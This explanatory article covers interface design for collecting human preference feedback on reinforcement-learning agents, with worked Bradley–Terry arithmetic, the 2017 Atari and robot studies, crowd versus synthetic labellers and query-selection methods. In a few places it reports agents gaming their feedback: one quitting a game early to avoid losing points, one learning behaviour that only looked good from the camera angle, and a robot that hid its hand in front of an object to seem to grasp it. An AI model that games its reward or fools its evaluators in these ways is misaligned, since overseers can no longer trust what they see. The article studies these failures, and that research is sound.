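# Interface design for eliciting human feedback on AI agent behaviour

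## What a feedback screen asks and how the answers are used

Interface design for eliciting human feedback on AI agents covers the screens, buttons and questions that people use to judge an agent's behaviour. An agent here is a program that chooses actions step by step in an environment such as a game or a driving simulator. Most such agents learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program collects a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. A programmer usually writes the rule for giving reward, but for many tasks that rule is hard to write. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give the example of self-driving cars in a busy city, where a suitable rule is far from obvious. They also mention agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

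People can supply the missing standard by watching the agent and judging its behaviour. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two research groups independently introduced this approach in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to video games and simulated robots, using a screen that showed two short clips. Language model developers later adopted the same method, using pairs of written replies instead of clips.

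In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues illustrate their screens with an example in which a person sees two recordings of an agent driving a simulated racing car. By the end of the left recording the car has barely moved, while in the right one it has taken a bend and stayed on the road. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, here how far to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Each short recording is called a clip. Papers call the underlying data a trajectory segment because it is a stretch of a longer run, and it holds the situation and the action at every step. The racing-car clips were 20 steps long, and those of Christiano and colleagues lasted one to two seconds.

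A query consists of the two clips and every question the person must answer before moving on. Answering a query can take one click or several. A preference is the person's answer that one clip is better or that the two are equal.

### From one click to training

The person prefers the right-hand clip and clicks Right. The software turns this answer into a preference label µ, a number between 0 and 1, and stores it with the two clips. A label of 1 means full preference for the first clip (here the left one), 0 means full preference for the second, and 0.5 means no preference, so clicking Right gives µ = 0. Kazantzidis and colleagues also use values in between to encode the reason for a preference, but the arithmetic stays the same.

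The stored answers serve to train a reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour. It takes one situation and one action and returns a number. The person, though, judged whole clips. To connect the two, the training software adds up the scores of all the steps in a clip. Write R₁ for the sum over the first clip and R₂ for the sum over the second. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons then gives the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

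P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums, as the right-hand form shows. Suppose the reward model, early in training, gives the stationary car a total of 3 and the car on the bend a total of 2. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the model predicts a chance of 1 / 1.37, or about 73%, that the person will choose the left clip. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

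The person clicked Right, so the prediction was a poor one. The cross-entropy loss puts a figure on how poor:

L = −Σ [ µ log P(first preferred) + (1 − µ) log P(second preferred) ]

The sum runs over all stored answers, and P(second preferred) is 1 minus P(first preferred). With µ = 0, only the second term remains, so the loss for this answer is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. If the reward model had given the higher total to the car on the bend, again by a margin of 1, the loss would have been −log 0.73, or about 0.31. Training changes the network in many small steps to reduce the total loss.

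Choosing which number a button stores as the label µ also decides how far apart the reward model is trained to score the two clips. For a single answer, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap R₁ − R₂ is P(first preferred) − µ. Its size is 0.73 in the bad case above and 0.27 in the good case, so an answer that the model predicted badly changes the model more. With a label of 0.5, the slope reaches zero when the two clips have equal totals, and with a label of 0.75, it reaches zero when the first clip's total is about 1.1 higher. With a label of 0 or 1, the slope never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap, though more and more weakly.

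In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the car's policy so that the car collects high scores from the reward model. In the design of Christiano and colleagues, the agent keeps practising while people make comparisons and the reward model is fitted to them. The click on Right affects the car's behaviour only through the reward model, which also scores bends that nobody has judged.

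Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a person may judge an entire recording by one salient part. Someone may reject a clip because of a swerve in its last half second, but the formula contains only a total over all the steps, so the information about which moment mattered is lost. The reward model then needs many more comparisons, with the swerve in some clips and not in others, before it can attribute the low score to the right moment.

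### What the formula assumes about the person

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person has fixed preferences and makes mistakes mainly when two clips are close. But people also press the wrong button when the clips are very different. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability then can't exceed 0.95, which reduces the effect of a single mistaken click, and the 0.73 in the example becomes 0.71.

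Kaufmann and colleagues describe another correction, which multiplies the difference in reward by a coefficient for the person's reliability. For a difference of 1, a coefficient of 2 raises the probability that the person chooses the higher-reward clip to 0.88, and a coefficient of 0.5 lowers it to 0.62. A careless person comparing very different clips can give the same pattern of answers as a careful person comparing similar ones, so researchers need calibration questions for which they already know the underlying reward to estimate the coefficient.

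Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress and attention may shift what people prefer while they compare the outputs of language models. A large number of answers will average out these shifts if they go in all directions, but if working conditions push most people the same way, the reward model will learn the shift however many answers are collected. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measurements of the effect.

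There is some evidence of drift in a different task. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, and agreement between them fell. The paper treats the longer runs as a symptom of fatigue. Only two of the three annotators showed the trend clearly, and labelling texts is quite different from comparing clips of a car, so the result is a reason for caution rather than an estimate of how much drift to expect in clip comparisons.

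The design of the screen can also change people's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists interface design, instructions and fatigue among the factors that human judgments vary with. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research in which people partly construct their preferences while answering, so the method of asking helps shape them. If that is right, µ always partly reflects how the question was asked, as well as what the person wanted beforehand.

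### The designer's choices

The designer of a feedback screen has to decide what to show the person, which answers to offer, whether to ask for a reason, when to present the query, and what to mark in advance.

A feedback screen can show a single moment, a clip or a whole run. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared short clips nearly as fast as single moments, and that the clip comparisons were much more useful for training. Longer recordings give more context but make it harder to work out which part led to the judgment. The camera angle also matters. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a case in which an agent learned behaviour that looked good only from the camera angle shown to the people judging it. The designer also chooses how many recordings to show. People rating one clip have to supply their own standard of comparison, whereas a second clip gives them one. Ranking many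 clips provides more information per query but takes more mental effort.

The choice of permitted answers matters because it affects the data. Under the conventions of Christiano and colleagues, the four usual answers are treated as follows.

| Answer | What the software stores | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Left | µ = 1 | raises the left total relative to the right |
| Right | µ = 0 | raises the right total relative to the left |
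| Equal | µ = 0.5 | pulls the two totals together |
| Skip (cannot compare) | nothing | none |

Equal and Skip are easy to confuse but do different things. Kazantzidis and colleagues used Equal for clips that showed similarly safe or similarly unsafe driving, and Skip for ambiguous clips and visual glitches in the simulation. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, many other studies treat "cannot decide" as equal, and at least one omits the equal option on the grounds that ties are too rare to matter. Without that option, a person who sees no difference must pick a side, and the software records the choice as a full preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which deals with ratings for language models, identifies this as a common failure, because a rating that someone has to give while unsure may not reflect any preference at all.

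A screen can also ask for a reason, because the choice alone doesn't show what the person liked. The person who clicked Right may have liked how far the car went, that it stayed on the road, or how smoothly it turned, and the label is the same in each case. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that each comparison carries little information and that a reward model can easily credit the wrong feature. A reason narrows down the possibilities, but it adds something to read and often another click. Metz and colleagues list expressiveness and ease as the two qualities that matter from the human side, and here a designer has to trade one against the other.

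A system can send queries while the agent is working or afterwards. In the live version, the system pauses as the car approaches the bend, and the person judges the proposed actions before the car carries one out. This can prevent an accident, but someone must be on hand throughout, and Kazantzidis and colleagues consider such continuous oversight an infeasible burden. They instead show recordings afterwards, taken from a learned simulation so that no real car has to leave the road. Other systems send no queries and let people comment whenever they like. Silence is then ambiguous. Metz and colleagues note that it can be read as agreement, though the person may just have looked away.

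### Two meanings of "default"

The remaining choice is what is already marked when the query appears. A preselected answer, which the software records unless the person changes it, is commonly called a default. Papers also use the word in "default justification", a catch-all reason for a preference. It applies when no listed safety reason does, for instance when both cars stayed on the road and one got further.

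A catch-all reason and a preselected answer can occur separately. A screen may list a catch-all reason but preselect nothing, so the person has to click that reason like any other. Another screen may list no reasons and open with Equal already selected.

An option can also be both a meaningful answer and the preselected one. On one of the screens that Kazantzidis and colleagues built, for a track with potholes and other cars, the list of reasons includes an option named Default, which is always preselected to save a click. The name refers to a kind of reason, not to the preselection. A person who looks for a safety problem and finds none leaves Default in place, and so does a person who never reads the list. Their stored answers are identical, so the label doesn't show whether a person considered the reasons.

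Saving that click helps because human answers are scarce. An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can watch, so Christiano and colleagues aimed to make as few queries as possible. The burden of answering also affects the answers, since tired people may stop deliberating, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that hurried people may judge by superficial features.

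## Comparing two clips in Atari games and simulated robots

In a 2017 study, Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips at a time. The person pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key for a tie, or the down key for "can't tell". Answers took three to five seconds on average. The team tested this interface on eight simulated robots and seven Atari games. Paid contractors gave most of the answers.

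The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds and the game clips about 1.7. The team chose these lengths based on how long people took to compare clips. With very short clips, raters needed a while to understand the situation, so shortening the clips further saved little time. With longer clips, the time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the team aimed for the shortest clips in that range. The reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame.

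The software trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and showed the pairs on which their predictions differed most. This rule was crude, and in some tasks the agent learned better from randomly chosen pairs. It also did not account for how hard a pair was to judge, whereas later researchers chose questions partly for how easy they were to answer.

### The contractors' instructions

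Contractors received instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw, along with a definition of "better" for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the central joint should move to the right, and its height was the tiebreaker when two clips were close. For Reacher, a robot arm with a target to reach, staying at a medium distance from the target was better than being close for a while and then far away.

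Before judging Atari clips, contractors had to play the game for five minutes, because short clips are hard to understand for someone who has never played it. They were to ignore how many lives the agent had left. They were to treat its play as average if it was already dead when the clip began, but as bad if the clip showed it dying.

People could answer "can't tell" when they didn't understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate. The software discarded these answers, so they took people's time without adding to the training data. The Atari instructions asked contractors to use the option only when truly confused, which may have led mildly confused people to guess instead.

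Because the rules were so specific, the contractors were mostly applying someone else's standard. The experiments are good evidence that people can communicate a known goal by comparing clips, but weaker evidence about how well the method captures what people themselves want.

### Human and synthetic answers in 2017

All of these tasks already had a programmed reward, which the team hid from the agent. With that reward, they could compare people with a synthetic labeller, software that adds up the reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total, without the errors people make when they misread a clip or get tired.

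People answered 700 queries per robot task and 5,500 per game, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Because these costs were already similar, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of queries much further.

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 answers did nearly as well as those that learned from the programmed reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a many-legged robot, where they did clearly better. The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn. The programmed reward included a similar bonus, but it helped less.

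In most of the games, human answers did about as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often only matched a synthetic set 40% smaller. The team suggested possible causes: mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the answers on narrow parts of the game.

Two games stood out. In Qbert, where a character jumps between blocks to change their colour, the agent never got past the first level with human answers. The team thought the short clips might be confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human answers worked better than the synthetic labeller's. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes, so it can learn little from either the programmed reward or the synthetic labeller. People tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting agent did better than one trained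 with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score.

Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results average three or five runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. An author, rather than a contractor, gave the answers for two of the robot tasks.

The method is most useful where no programmed reward exists. The researchers taught Hopper to do backflips with 900 queries in under an hour, and taught an Enduro car to keep level with the traffic with about 1,300 queries. They answered these queries themselves, so the two cases don't show whether contractors without their expertise could teach the same behaviours.

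They also found that people have to keep answering while the agent learns. When the software collected all the answers at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The camera view can also mislead people. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post about the same work, describes a robot that placed its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the clip as a visual cue.

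### What the follow-up changed

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added recordings of play to the comparisons, which reduced the number of answers needed. With recordings and 3,400 synthetic labels, even the result in the worst game was better than the median result with 6,800 labels and no recordings.

The same work gives a better explanation of the trouble with Qbert. Over short stretches, human answers did not distinguish an agent that had covered one tile from one that had covered two, while synthetic answers did. In Montezuma's Revenge, human answers failed where synthetic ones succeeded, partly because the reward model was sensitive to mistaken labels there. People also penalised the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do. They were right by their own standard and did worse only when measured against the game's score. The same difficulty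 affects most comparisons of people with synthetic labellers, since these usually use the programmed reward both to produce the synthetic answers and to grade the result.

### What a bare comparison leaves out

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that a single choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose a person compares a car that crashes with one that stays on the road, and then compares two cars, one of which steers slightly more smoothly. If the better clip is on the left both times, the software stores µ = 1 for both comparisons.

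The reward model can recover strength only indirectly, from how consistently people choose across many similar pairs, and that takes a lot of answers.

Response time could provide the same information without extra effort from the person, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that response times often correlate with the differences in value that models learn from choices alone. Response times would be harder to interpret for clips, because the 2017 raters took longer over longer clips regardless of preference, and someone who looked away from the screen would appear undecided.

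The comparison also doesn't record the reason for the choice. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) quoted a suggestion that people might use language or point to the parts of the screen that show good behaviour. Later, some designers tried lists of reasons, and others built displays of many clips.

One recent test shows why asking for reasons doesn't automatically help. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of paths taken by a simulated off-road robot. People chose the better path and ticked one or more reasons, such as safe clearance or smoothness. The reward model had to predict both the choice and the reasons, and the robot then learned from the model's scores together with a programmed reward. Three annotators judged the resulting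 behaviour without knowing which version they were watching.

At the lower of two weights for the human reward, adding reasons raised the annotators' preference rate from 33% to 65%. But a mathematical penalty on large or abruptly changing scores, which requires nothing from the person, reached 68% alone, and adding reasons to it brought no improvement (67%). At the higher weight, the rate was 82% with the penalty alone and 80% with both. The robot kept the most distance from obstacles when the training used both, so the reasons may have helped with safety in particular.

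### Two thousand people against a synthetic labeller

Since human answers are expensive, most research on learning from preferences uses synthetic labellers instead. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is reliable. They recruited 2,033 people through a crowdsourcing platform to judge a simulated walking robot on three tasks: standing, walking and running. Participants could choose from the same four answers as in the 2017 study.

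Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. Each of the ten rounds had 200 pairs, and the software used 100 of them for training. It dropped the pairs, at most 27 per round, on which most people answered "cannot tell". The table gives the results as human / synthetic, where 1.0 means the robot did as well as one that learned from the programmed reward.

| Stage of training | Stand | Walk | Run |
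|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test after one round, same clips for both | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Full training, up to the last round of answers | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Full training, after the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The crowd did better than the synthetic labeller at the start, when the robot's movements were close to random. The synthetic labeller never declared a tie in that round, so it recorded a full preference even when the programmed reward hardly differed between the clips. The crowd gave ties and split votes, and Metcalf and colleagues think these weaker preferences explain the crowd's advantage.

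The gap in the last row is harder to interpret. After the last round, the robot kept practising without new answers, and the reward models trained on human answers were less useful for this. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people cannot guide a robot as precisely once its behaviour is close to the target. However, people agreed with each other more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. Either many people missed the same fine differences, or they shared a standard that differed from the programmed one. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because they were also calculated from the programmed reward.

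In the paper's example of walking learned from human answers, the robot runs, with both feet off the ground. The instructions may have contributed to this. The walking instructions, which came from the 2017 experiments, asked for movement to the right and, in a near-tie, for height, but didn't rule out running.

High agreement did not reliably indicate useful answers. The walking robot scored 0.56 when the reward model trained only on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, compared with 0.87 when it trained on randomly chosen pairs. Selecting pairs for high agreement leaves out contested comparisons, which also carry information.

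The results suggest that, for methods tested only with simulated users, comparisons made earlier in training will probably hold for people, but claims about final performance are likely to be too optimistic. The majority vote of 50 people is also much less noisy than the answers of the one or two people a real system might rely on. A synthetic labeller is close to useless for questions of interface design because it doesn't look at a screen, so it can't be confused by a camera angle or swayed by a preselected answer.

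### Uni-RLHF and its checks on crowd workers

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, built a shared platform so that researchers wouldn't each have to write their own screens. It stores five types of feedback in standard formats:

- a comparison of two clips
- a separate comparison for each attribute, such as speed or stride
- a rating of one clip
- boxes around the important objects in an image
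- marks at the key moments of a run

For the boxes, software highlights every object beforehand and the person removes the irrelevant ones, which is a form of pre-annotation.

About 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning supplied the answers. They saw five worked examples with an expert's analysis, and the team discarded labels from workers who did badly on questions that experts had already answered. In a test on left turns in a driving simulator, these steps brought the workers' agreement with the experts to 98%. This screening checks whether workers follow the experts' standard, so it would also exclude someone with a consistent but different idea of good driving.

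On three driving tasks, agents trained on crowd answers succeeded 71% of the time on average, against 63% with synthetic answers and 70% with a programmed reward that balanced eight factors. The Atari results differ from those of 2017. In Enduro, agents trained on crowd and synthetic answers scored almost the same (191.5 and 189.5 points), and in Qbert those trained on crowd answers did better (about 11,300 against 8,200). These results don't overturn the earlier ones, because the agents learned from a fixed set of recorded play instead of practising for themselves. In Enduro, an agent that learns from recordings of competent driving doesn't have to discover overtaking by chance.

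Yuan and colleagues studied comparisons in much more detail than the other types of feedback. Other researchers have since reused their code, for example in *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### Small studies with real people since 2025

The closest recent counterpart to the 2017 experiments is *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), in which a single annotator compared 1.25-second clips to train a drone to fly loops. The annotator could pick a clip, call a tie or answer "I can't tell", and the software replaced every pair the annotator couldn't judge. Collecting 1,000 labels took 1,064 pairs, and the whole process, including training, lasted 4 hours and 43 minutes. The drone then flew the loops in the real world.

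The annotator had also written the programmed reward for the task, yet their preferences matched the reward's ranking on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties. Chance would give about 50%. Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the formula, which leaves out qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but with only one annotator, it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from that person's inconsistency. They also note that an observer can't see control-level quantities such as energy use.

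Other teams report smaller gaps in agent performance between human and synthetic feedback. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven sets of robot data was 75.5 with human answers and 78.6 with synthetic ones. Four people labelled four of the sets, and the other three reused human labels from 2023. The largest drop, from 108.1 to 90.8, was on a walking robot. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), simulated ratings of single clips led to slightly better performance than ratings from eight participants. The participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar programmed reward, which a simulated rater would not do.

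*Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers each clip's total programmed reward above the animation, as a reference for ambiguous pairs, and told them to avoid ties. In ambiguous pairs, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, even though seeing the totals should push answers towards the programmed reward. They did so because high-scoring movement can look clumsy to a person.

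## Choosing questions that people can answer in a driving simulator

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of clips by how much their reward models disagreed. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues instead generated each pair of drives by a simulated car so that the answer would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. Their method learned the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions. Sadigh and other colleagues later found that this method tends to produce pairs that people can hardly tell apart, so they replaced it with one that accounts for how sure the person is likely to be of the answer.

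### The car and its four features

The person watches two recordings of a car on a highway, in a two-dimensional view with another car nearby, and picks the better drive. The software produces each drive by applying five settings of steering and acceleration in turn, each for ten time steps.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses four numbers, called features, to describe a drive. Each is an average over the whole recording.

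| Feature | Value at each step | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lane position | exp(−30d²), with d the distance to the nearest lane centre | 1 in the centre of a lane, falling towards 0 away from it |
| Speed | (v − 1)², with v the speed in the simulator's units | 0 at a reference speed, higher for faster or slower driving |
| Heading | cos θ, with θ the angle between car and road | 1 when the car points along the road |
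| Closeness to the other car | exp(−7x² − 3y²), with x and y the horizontal and vertical distances | near 1 when the cars almost touch, near 0 when they are far apart |

The reward for a drive is a weighted sum of these features:

R = ω₁Φ₁ + ω₂Φ₂ + ω₃Φ₃ + ω₄Φ₄

Someone who wants to keep well clear of other cars has a negative weight on closeness. The software only has to learn the four weights, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network. A few dozen answers can therefore be enough here, compared with the 700 used to train the simulated robots in 2017. But the software can't learn a preference that lies outside the four features, such as a dislike of jerky steering.

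The software doesn't settle on a single set of weights. It keeps many candidate weightings, each with a probability, and updates them after every answer:

P(ω | answer) ∝ P(answer | ω) × P(ω)

P(answer | ω) comes from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the rewards of the two drives under the weighting ω. After the person answers, the probability rises for weightings that made that answer likely and falls for the others.

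### Volume removal and information gain

The software picks one question at a time because planning the best series of questions in advance is intractable in general. In their main experiments, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 pairs of drives from random controls and had the software score every pair before each question.

Volume removal, the rule of Sadigh and colleagues, picks the pair whose answer removes the most probability from the candidates. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a problem with this rule using the example of a car that has to learn how fast its owner wants to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. A correct answer to whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would rule out half of the possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference, so the answer will be close to a coin toss.

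Their alternative is information gain. It uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. For a pair of drives Q with answer q,

information gain = H(q | Q) − average over ω of H(q | ω, Q)

The left-hand term is the software's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The term after the minus sign is how unsure the person is expected to be about the answer if their weights are known. A pair scores well if the software can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

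An example with made-up numbers shows how the two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose only two equally likely candidate weightings remain, one for a hurried driver and one for a cautious driver. In the near-identical pair, the car merges at 25.1 mph in one clip and 24.9 mph in the other. The reward for the faster clip is 0.1 higher for the hurried driver and 0.1 lower for the cautious one. In the overtaking pair, the car passes a slower vehicle in one clip and stays behind it in the other. The reward for overtaking is 3 higher for the hurried driver and 2 lower for the cautious one.

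| | Near-identical pair | Overtaking pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the hurried driver picks the faster clip | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the cautious driver picks it | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Average of the two, which is the software's prediction | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| **Volume removal score** | **0.500** | **0.497** |
| Software's uncertainty (bits) | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Person's expected uncertainty (bits) | 0.998 | 0.401 |
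| **Information gain (bits)** | **0.002** | **0.595** |

The volume removal score is 1 minus the sum of the squared average chances of the two answers, and it can't exceed 0.5. It depends only on those averages, so the near-identical pair scores slightly higher. But the overtaking pair's information gain is about 300 times higher. Picking the faster clip raises the probability of the hurried weighting from 50% to 89% for the overtaking pair, but only to 52% for the near-identical pair.

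Volume removal goes wrong because it counts probability before the software rescales it to add up to 1. When the two clips are identical, every candidate predicts either answer with a chance of one half, so any answer halves the probability of every candidate. This counts as removing half the volume, although rescaling restores every candidate's original probability. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that a pair of identical clips is therefore a best possible question under this rule. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), concludes that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually stops at another pair before finding this optimum.

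The 2019 paper also claimed to prove that choosing questions one at a time by information gain produces a series close to the best possible one. The 2021 article withdraws this guarantee, so the argument above and experiments are now the only support for using information gain.

Under information gain, a pair also counts as easy when the two total rewards are far apart, even if the person has to weigh speed, lane position and distance at once to see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues partly address this by subtracting a penalty from each pair's information gain. One version of the penalty is smaller for pairs that differ mainly in one feature, since people may find these easier to interpret.

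The same subtraction gives a stopping rule, which ends the session when no remaining question would provide more information than the amount subtracted for the effort of answering it. To use this rule with people, a designer has to set that amount in bits by deciding how much information justifies another ten seconds of someone's time. Bıyık and colleagues set it from the point at which learning levelled off for simulated users, so they have tested the stopping rule but not a realistic value for human effort.

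### The "about equal" answer

To learn from an "about equal" answer, the software needs a model of when people give it. Bıyık and colleagues add one number, δ, for the smallest difference in reward that a person notices:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R₁ − R₂)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(first preferred) × P(second preferred)

When δ = 0, people always notice a difference, so the chance of "about equal" is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. When δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, and two drives have the same reward, the chance of "about equal" is 46% and the chance of choosing each drive is 27%. If the rewards differ by 3, the chance is 88% for the better drive, 10% for "about equal" and 2% for the worse drive.

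An answer of "about equal" lowers the probability of weightings that predict a large difference between the two drives. Choosing one drive also becomes stronger evidence, because the person could have said "about equal" instead. Since the software can now predict when people will see no difference, identical drives are no longer an optimal question, even under volume removal.

With simulated users, the button reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. Part of the benefit came from the "about equal" answers. When Bıyık and colleagues discarded them, as Christiano and colleagues had done with "can't tell", learning slowed for the car and for two simulated robots. The button still helped when each simulated user had a different δ that the software did not know. But these users followed the formula that the software assumed. The people in the studies described next had to choose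 a side every time, so none of this work tests how real people use the button.

### What people found easy

Fifteen people answered questions about the simulated car and about a simulated robot that throws an object into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Before starting, they ranked the features, which were described in plain language, to keep their answers consistent. Each person then answered 30 questions per task in random order, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, without knowing which was which. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose, and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

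In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as easier (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, a difference that was statistically significant for the car and the throwing robot.

Accuracy is harder to establish, because only the participants knew what they wanted. For the car and the throwing robot, Bıyık and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each set of learned weights and showed people both. People significantly preferred the one learned from information-gain questions. The study counted wrong answers only for simulated users, who gave far fewer with information gain than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with randomly chosen pairs. The improvement was mainly in the early questions. The human studies show that information gain avoids the fault in volume removal, but they didn't include random pairs, so they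 don't show that people find its questions easier than randomly chosen ones.

The formulas don't account for the time people spend waiting for each question, which was a problem in another study in the 2021 article. Fifteen people taught the robot arm to reach a target in two ways: by steering it through the task five times, and by steering it once and then answering 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. They preferred the version with comparisons and thought the arm did the task better, but they did not find it easier to use. Several complained that the software took too long to generate each question (about 45 seconds), and one found the comparisons tricky to understand.

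### Asking which feature mattered

Even an easy comparison provides at most one bit of information. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added a second question to each comparison of two drives, asking which feature was most responsible for the preference. This early form of structured justification used a fixed list of seven features: distance from the lane centre, distance from the road edge, heading, distance to other cars, speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and not reversing.

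These were also the features in the reward, so each reason corresponds to one weight. The software assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference, meaning the weight of the feature multiplied by how much the drives differ in it:

P(person names feature f) = exp(β ωf |ΔΦf|) / Σᵢ exp(β ωᵢ |ΔΦᵢ|)

Here β measures how reliably people identify the right feature.

Suppose the left-hand car drives faster and also keeps further from the other car, by one unit each. One candidate weighting puts 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on distance, and the other does the reverse. Both give the left-hand drive the same advantage of 1, so clicking Left doesn't help show which weighting is right. The person then names distance as the reason for the choice. With β = 2.5, the value used in the simulations, this answer has an 82% chance under the weighting that favours distance and an 18%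 chance under the other. If the two weightings were equally likely before, the one that favours distance is now 82% likely. With comparisons alone, getting this information would have taken another pair, with the faster car driving closer.

The software treats the choice and the reason as separate evidence, so a person who clicks the wrong clip but names the right feature still provides useful information. It also accepts a reason that contradicts the choice. This allows for mistakes but loses a possible check on careless answers.

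In simulations with 20 different true weightings, adding the feature question led to more accurate weights for the same number of queries, even when the simulated users made mistakes. Unexpectedly, the few real people in a pilot study also answered the comparison itself more reliably when a feature question came with it. Their reliability coefficient rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which corresponds to an increase from 83% to over 99% correct answers when the reward difference is 1. Basu and colleagues suggest that the software may have picked easier pairs, since it favoured drives that differed in only a few features. Participants felt that naming a feature helped them compare.

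Not everyone can name a single feature, so Basu and colleagues also tried an "I don't know" option that skips the second question but keeps the comparison. In a simulated test, this option raised the probability assigned to the true weighting after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016. But when the software also predicted which questions people would skip and chose questions accordingly, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues had expected a better model of the person to help. They suspect that the model interacts badly with volume removal, the method they used to choose questions. They didn't repeat the test with information gain, so it's unclear whether predicting skips is a bad idea in general.

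Ten students then took part in the main experiment. Each answered 20 comparisons without reasons and 20 with reasons, and could skip the feature question. Every drive was the best one under some plausible weighting, so people compared sensible ways of driving rather than random steering. Afterwards they watched pairs of new drives in ten test situations. One drive in each pair used the weights learned with reasons, and the other used the weights learned without them. The students chose the drive learned with reasons 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on whether it matched what they wanted and whether they would like to ride in the car. On the seven-point scale, they rated the feature questions 5.8 for usefulness and 6.3 for helping people to compare.

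Each query with a reason contains two questions, though, and Basu and colleagues matched the number of queries rather than the time or effort they took. Answering twenty queries with reasons might take as long as answering thirty or more without, and the experiment doesn't show which would teach the car more. The participants were also comfortable with the list of features, and all had at least a year of driving experience.

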